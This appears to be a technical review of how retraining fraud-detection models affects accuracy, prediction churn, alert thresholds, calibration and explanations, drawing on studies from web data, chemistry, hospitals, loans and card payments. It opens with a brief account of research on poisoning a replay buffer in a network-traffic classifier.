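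Ariffin and colleagues tested replay with false labels in the buffer. When they gave every stored record a random incorrect label, accuracy on network traffic fell from 99.95% to about 0.5%. In a subtler attack, they changed the timing features of some stored records and labelled them benign. Overall accuracy stayed above 97%, but in the six tests with a valid estimate, the model missed at least 95% of attacks with the same timing pattern.

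Both attacks assume that someone can write to the buffer. Undetected fraud causes a milder form of the same problem without such access, because every update can replay the fraudulent payment as genuine until someone corrects its label.

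## Evidence on how scores, alerts and explanations change after an update

An update can change a model's decisions without changing its accuracy. Suppose the old and new versions are each right on 95 of 100 payments. They make identical decisions if they share all five mistakes, but disagree on ten payments if they share none, because the new version then corrects five old errors and adds five of its own.

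Prediction churn, the share of cases on which two versions give different decisions, is 0% in the first situation and 10% in the second. A case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong is a negative flip, and the reverse is a positive flip. With only two possible decisions, every disagreement is one or the other:

churn = positive flips + negative flips

change in accuracy = positive flips − negative flips

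In fraud detection, churn among alerts is more informative than churn over all payments, which can look negligible because both versions of the model give nearly every payment a low score. Suppose each version flags 100 of a day's 330,000 payments, and 60 payments appear on both lists. The versions disagree on 80 payments, a churn of 0.02%, but 40 of the investigators' 100 alerts are different.

### Training a new version to agree with the old one

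*Launch and Iterate* (Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues at Google, 2016) studies churn partly because it makes improvements hard to verify. If a new classifier raises accuracy from 90% to 91%, it can disagree with the old one on anywhere from 1% to 19% of cases. At 1%, every difference is an improvement, and labelling ten of the differing cases is enough to confirm the gain. At 19%, the new classifier is right in only 10 of every 19 differences, and confirming the gain takes almost 1,000 labels. A team that checks 100 cards a day would need about ten days.

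Their main remedy changes the training targets, which are normally +1 and −1. With the default settings, the new target is the average of the label and the old model's output if the old model was right about a case, and half the label if it was wrong. A fraud that the old model scored at 0.6 gets a target of 0.8, while a fraud that it missed gets 0.5. As with distillation, this weakens learning most on the frauds that the old model missed.

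The method reduced churn by 14% to 46% across all nine combinations of three web datasets and three learning algorithms, and accuracy changed by at most 0.4 percentage points. The effect on how easily an improvement could be confirmed was mixed. On Twitter data, the chance of confirming one using 100 cases where the old and new models disagreed rose from 42% to 87% for a support vector machine but fell from about 42% to 16% for a random forest.

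*Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) focuses on negative flips. Two image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights were both 78.3% accurate, but their predictions differed on 10.4% of the test photographs. To reduce negative flips, the paper introduces focal distillation, which penalises differences between the new and old models' raw outputs, six times as heavily on images that the old model classified correctly. The table shows the results of training the same smaller network twice on the same photographs.

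| Training of the new version | Error rate | Negative flips |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 30.29% | 6.44% |
| Ordinary distillation | 31.12% | 3.90% |
| Focal distillation | 30.47% | 2.35% |
| Ensembles of 16 networks for both versions | 25.98% | 1.70% |

Here the new version had nothing new to learn, so copying the old one did little harm. It did more harm when the new version had twice as many training images. Ordinary training then reduced the error rate from 28.6% to 23.7%, with 4.0% negative flips, which implies 8.9% positive flips. Focal distillation lowered negative flips to 2.9%, but it also lowered positive flips to about 6.5%, so about two corrections were lost for each new error avoided.

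Starting from the old weights, as an incremental update does, did not prevent negative flips either.

### Churn caused by new training data

A fraud model's training data changes with every update, and this can change its predictions on individual cases (churn) even if the underlying patterns stay the same. Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, measured this effect on nine chemistry datasets. They repeatedly trained small networks, each on a new random sample from the same training set. On average, two networks differed in accuracy by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points but disagreed on 8.0% to 21.8% of the test molecules.

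Shortlists of the ten most promising molecules were often even less stable. Of the molecules on either of two lists, the share that appeared on both ranged from 0.03 to 0.56, depending on the dataset. At 0.56, two lists share about seven molecules, and at 0.03 they usually share one or none. These shortlists resemble a fraud team's list of alerts because in both cases only the top of the ranking matters.

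Averaging five networks trained on different samples reduced churn by 40% to 54%. Averaging networks trained on the same sample had no consistent effect, although it had worked well in Yan and colleagues' photograph experiment. The difference makes sense because averaging can only smooth out what varies among the networks. Only the randomness in training varied in the photograph experiment, while the data also varied in the chemistry experiment. The Worldline ensemble in which each network skipped random days resembles the approach that worked in chemistry, but its published scores do not include churn.

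Prastalo and Jablonka reduced churn further by training two networks on different samples and penalising differences between their predictions. This cut churn by a median of 45% compared with averaging two networks, which takes about the same computing time.

Daily retraining on a two-month window would probably cause less churn than in these experiments. Two of the chemistry samples shared only about 40% of their molecules, whereas consecutive 61-day windows share 60 days of payments. The training sets were also small, with 304 to 4,658 molecules, though a daily chunk of payments may contain no more frauds than that.

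### When an update adds new information

An update may also add a data source that covers only some cases, such as data from a bank's phone app, which some customers do not have. Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, studied this problem in hospital emergency departments. They predicted which of 78,475 visits would end in admission, using only what was known three hours after arrival. About 83% of visits had laboratory results by then.

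One study compared a model retrained on the old inputs with one that also used laboratory results. Each model flagged the riskiest 20% of visits.

| Share of admitted patients flagged | Old inputs | Laboratory results added | Results added, separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.9% | 38.4% | 38.1% |
| With laboratory results | 37.5% | 41.6% | 39.8% |
| Without laboratory results | 18.8% | 4.2% | 18.7% |

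The new data improved the overall result, but almost no patients without tests remained on the list. With a fixed risk cutoff, the updated model flagged 23.2% of visits instead of 20.0%, but still found only 5.8% of the admitted patients without tests.

The updated model still overestimated these patients' risk, but by less than the model with the old inputs. The old inputs led to a prediction that 33.9% of untested patients would be admitted, while the updated model predicted 26.7% and the true figure was 22.7%. Some of the alerts were therefore lost because the update reduced an overestimate. For every untested patient who was later admitted but no longer flagged, the updated model flagged about three more tested patients who were later admitted. A hospital might still reject that trade-off, since an early alert may be most useful for a patient nobody has tested yet.

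Separate thresholds solved most of the problem by reserving the same share of alerts for untested patients as under the old inputs. This worsened the overall result by 0.3 percentage points. At a second hospital, the model flagged 22.6% of untested admitted patients with the old inputs, 4.9% after the update and 22.4% with separate thresholds.

A bank could see a similar effect on payments without the new app data, but the direction is harder to predict. If fraudsters avoid the app, missing data would raise a payment's score instead of lowering it. The bank could find out which had happened by measuring recall separately for payments with and without app data.

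### Why a fixed threshold can produce more alerts

Pr@100 always covers 100 alerts, but many systems flag every payment above a fixed score. Dadok (2018), in *Does Your Model Launch Have a SafetyNet?*, explains how this causes problems at Sift, which gives online businesses a fraud score from 0 to 100 for each event. Each business chooses its own threshold for reviewing or blocking events. A new model may rank events better and still put a different share of them above that threshold. An increase of one percentage point in the share of traffic sent to review gives reviewers 5% more work if the share was 20%, but triples their work if it was 0.5%.

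The number of alerts can change even if the ranking of payments stays the same. Suppose an operator replays more old frauds, raising the share of fraud in the training data from 1% to 2%. If the model otherwise learns the same patterns, the odds implied by every score roughly double, and a payment that used to score 0.33 now scores about 0.50. A threshold of 0.50 then flags every payment that used to score above about 0.33.

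Before a launch, Sift runs the old and new models on separate samples of traffic and compares the share of events above each whole-number score, looking for relative changes clearly larger than an accepted limit. It can then remap the new scores to match the old distribution or recommend a new threshold to the customer. Dadok does not report how often these shifts occurred or how well the remedies worked.

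*Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) describes a way to keep the meaning of a threshold fixed across model updates. For each new version, the operator scores a large set of genuine payments and converts every raw score into a false positive rate, the share of genuine payments that score at least as high. The operator then maps these rates to new scores on a fixed scale, where 0.5 always corresponds to a false positive rate of 0.1% and 0.7 to 0.01%.

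Berlin tested the method on a public set of 284,807 card payments, using 59,706 genuine payments to set the scale and another 139,315 to check it. For target rates between 10% and 0.1%, the actual rate was within 2.3% of the target in relative terms. At a target of 0.01%, the error was 7.2%, but only 13 payments exceeded the threshold, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.005% to 0.016%. Because the test used a single model and a random split of the data, it shows that the scale carries over to similar payments but doesn't show whether it stays accurate through a series of updates on a changing stream.

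Low alert rates require a lot of data. To estimate a false positive rate p to within a relative error r, an operator needs about

n = 4 / (r²p)

genuine payments. If the limit is 75 false alarms among 330,000 genuine payments a day, estimating the rate to within 10% takes about 1.8 million payments, or more than five days of traffic. Payments that recent may not have labels yet. Treating them all as genuine would be harmless for most of the scale but not at the top. If 25 of the 100 highest-scoring payments are frauds, the false positive rate there would appear a third too high.

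Even perfect recalibration stabilises only the false alarms. A wave of fraud would still add alerts, and a holiday could change the number of alerts by changing how genuine customers shop. Recalibration also keeps the new version's ranking, so its alerts may still go to different cards than the old version's did.

### Nine years of loan decisions

Another kind of recalibration adjusts scores to match the observed rate of fraud or default. Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, tested it on loans issued from 2010 to 2018, using a dataset of 1.35 million loans that starts in 2007. They trained boosted trees on the loans issued before 2010 and compared four policies:

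- The static policy never changed the model.
- Yearly recalibration kept the model's ranking but adjusted its probabilities to the previous year's defaults.
- Yearly retraining used the previous three years of loans.
- The triggered policy acted only when the data had shifted enough, and it led to one retraining and two recalibrations.

In the table, calibration error is the average gap between predicted and actual default rates. Volatility is the sum of the average year-to-year changes in AUC and calibration error. Cost counts five units for each retraining and one for each recalibration. The triggered policy's three updates add up to seven units, so its total of 12 probably also includes five for the initial training, which the static policy's total leaves out.

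| Policy | Mean AUC | Mean calibration error | Volatility | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 0.608 | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0 |
| Yearly recalibration | 0.608 | 0.026 | 0.042 | 9 |
| Yearly retraining | 0.661 | 0.025 | 0.031 | 45 |
| Triggered | 0.641 | 0.032 | 0.029 | 12 |

Yearly recalibration made the probabilities more accurate on average but less consistent from year to year. Rahman and Tabassum suggest the recalibration overreacted to short-term noise. Fraud rates can change faster than default rates, and in the Worldline data they varied more than threefold from day to day. A fraud team that recalibrated to last week's fraud rate could have the same problem, whereas Berlin's method does not use the fraud rate.

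The evidence that triggered updates are the most stable is weak. Rahman and Tabassum chose the trigger settings after comparing 69 combinations on the same nine years. A nearly identical policy with one fewer recalibration had a volatility of 0.035, higher than the static model's 0.032. The confidence intervals for all four policies overlap, and they may not be reliable, since the static model's estimate lies below its own interval of 0.033 to 0.078. This probably happened because the method for computing the intervals shuffled the years, which makes neighbouring years less alike.

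The higher AUC from retraining is more convincing, although the static model was trained only on loans issued between June 2007 and the end of 2009, during the financial crisis. The label timing is also unrealistic, because recalibrating for January with the previous year's loans assumes that the lender already knows whether a loan issued in December will default.

These scores describe whole years of loans. They do not show how many individual borrowers would have received a different decision after each update.

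### How explanations change

Investigators often see the reasons for an alert as well as its score. SHAP, a common explanation method, divides a model's score among its input features. *Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection* (Wu, 2026) used SHAP to track which features mattered most over 21 months of simulated card payments. One boosted-tree model was trained once, on the first three months, while another was retrained every month on all the data so far. The table gives the average distance between the feature importances of consecutive months, where zero means no change.

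| Payments explained | Model trained once | Model retrained monthly |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.012 | 0.037 |
| Frauds | 0.057 | 0.074 |
| Riskiest 1% | 0.043 | 0.061 |

Retraining increased the drift by about 0.02 in each group. For frauds, most of the drift occurred even without retraining, so that part came from the payments themselves or from chance differences between small samples.

Chance may account for much of this. With the fixed model, drift for all payments fell from 0.017 to 0.012 to 0.009 as the monthly sample grew from 1,000 to 2,000 to 5,000 payments. This is close to what sampling noise would produce, since it shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size. The fraud samples contained only 258 to 592 payments a month. At about 400 payments, the same pattern would give a drift of about 0.027 for all payments, almost half the 0.057 for frauds. The increase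 from 0.057 to 0.074 is harder to attribute to sample size, which was the same for both models, but Wu gives no confidence intervals and calls this part of the study exploratory.

*Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (Ozechi, 2026) tested whether an explanation from an old model still applies to its replacement. Ozechi used the IEEE-CIS transactions and an isolation forest, which looks for unusual payments without using fraud labels. He replaced the five features that each explanation ranked highest with typical values and measured how much the score changed. On a newer model, replacing the features from the old explanations changed the score 72% to 77% as much as replacing those from the newer model's own explanations. Replacing randomly chosen features had about a fifteenth of the effect of replacing those from the old explanations.

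Old explanations were still useful but less accurate than new ones, and the gap did not widen over the four test periods. But even a model's own top five features changed its score by only about 4%, because this detector spreads its decisions over about 200 features. A five-feature explanation therefore leaves out most of what determined the score, whichever model version produced it. After an update, operators should use the new version to explain new alerts and keep the old version to explain its past decisions.

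Ozechi also reports that retraining reduced the loss of detection performance but did not stop it. The static model's F1 fell from 0.27 in the first test period to 0.20 in the last, while the best retrained model's fell from 0.30 to 0.22. The relative declines are almost the same, so retraining gave a higher F1 throughout but hardly slowed its decline.

Ozechi trained a separate model on each of the four test periods and tested each one on all four. Even the model trained on the last period did worse on that period than on the first. The later payments must therefore have been harder for this type of detector, partly because fraud was less common, and forgetting or outdated training data cannot be the main explanation for the decline. A random forest trained on fraud labels showed no significant decline in ROC AUC over the same periods, so the later payments were not harder for every model.

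### Claims about deployed systems

ACI Worldwide, which sells fraud-prevention software to merchants and banks, says that with its incremental learning "nothing is lost" and that its models beat traditional ones by more than 5% after three months. Its *Incremental machine learning for fraud management* reports an advantage of more than 10% within three months of launch. Both figures could be true if they refer to different customers or measures, but ACI does not specify the measure, comparison model, data or test design in either account.

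The company also reports an 85% detection rate, a false positive ratio of 3:1 and a 75% reduction in fraud losses. If the ratio means three false alarms for every fraud detected, precision is 25%, close to the top-alert precision in the Worldline studies. The comparison means little without the number of alerts and the fraud rate.

Rescoring old payments after each update would be an easy way to test the claim that nothing is lost. In the 2024 Worldline study, plain incremental updating did worse on that test than every other method except EWC. ACI does not say what kind of model it uses, and even a model that keeps all its old components, as boosted trees do, can score old patterns differently after an update.

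ACI also says that the alert threshold stays "similar and stable" after each refresh. Dadok, by contrast, writes that retraining shifted scores at Sift, and that the company had to retrain often to capture new fraud patterns even though its models learned continuously. Sift reports that ROC AUC improved at every launch, but as the Worldline results showed, a higher AUC does not guarantee more precise alerts.

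More recent work describes safeguards in detail but reports few results. *PersonaAgent* (2026) describes a system that combines a fixed transaction-scoring model with regularly refreshed summaries of how each card is used. Before a refresh takes effect, automatic checks test for unexpected shifts in scores and losses in performance. If a check fails, the operator stops the release or restores the previous one. If the summaries are unavailable, the system uses the fixed model's score. The paper withholds the alert thresholds, the number of transactions and all absolute performance figures for confidentiality, so readers cannot judge how many alerts a typical refresh changes.
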